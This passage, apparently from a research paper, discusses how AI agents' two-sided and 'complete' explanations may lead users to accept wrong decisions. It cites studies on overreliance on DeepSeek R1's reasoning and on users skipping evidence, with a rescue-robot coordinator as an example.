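Most of the two-sided explanations in these experiments left the user to decide which side was stronger. An agent's complete explanation also includes the defeaters of the opposing reasons, so it presents the conflict as settled. Users could find a wrong decision harder to reject as a result, because refuting an objection generally persuades people more than ignoring it. None of these experiments compared supporting reasons alone with a complete explanation while varying whether the agent was right.

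A robot might explain that a weather station's reading was out of date when only the station's clock was wrong. Its owner may feel that the robot has already dealt with the objection, and never check. In a study by Palod and colleagues, when people found DeepSeek R1's written reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers, but their judgments were right only 56% of the time.

Other users will not read the opposing reasons at all. In Kornowicz's experiment, 34 of the 91 people who could request evidence skipped it for at least one of the four decisions, even though accurate estimates could earn them up to £6. A coordinator who reviews dozens of the rescue robot's decisions in a shift would have less time for each and no bonus for reading.
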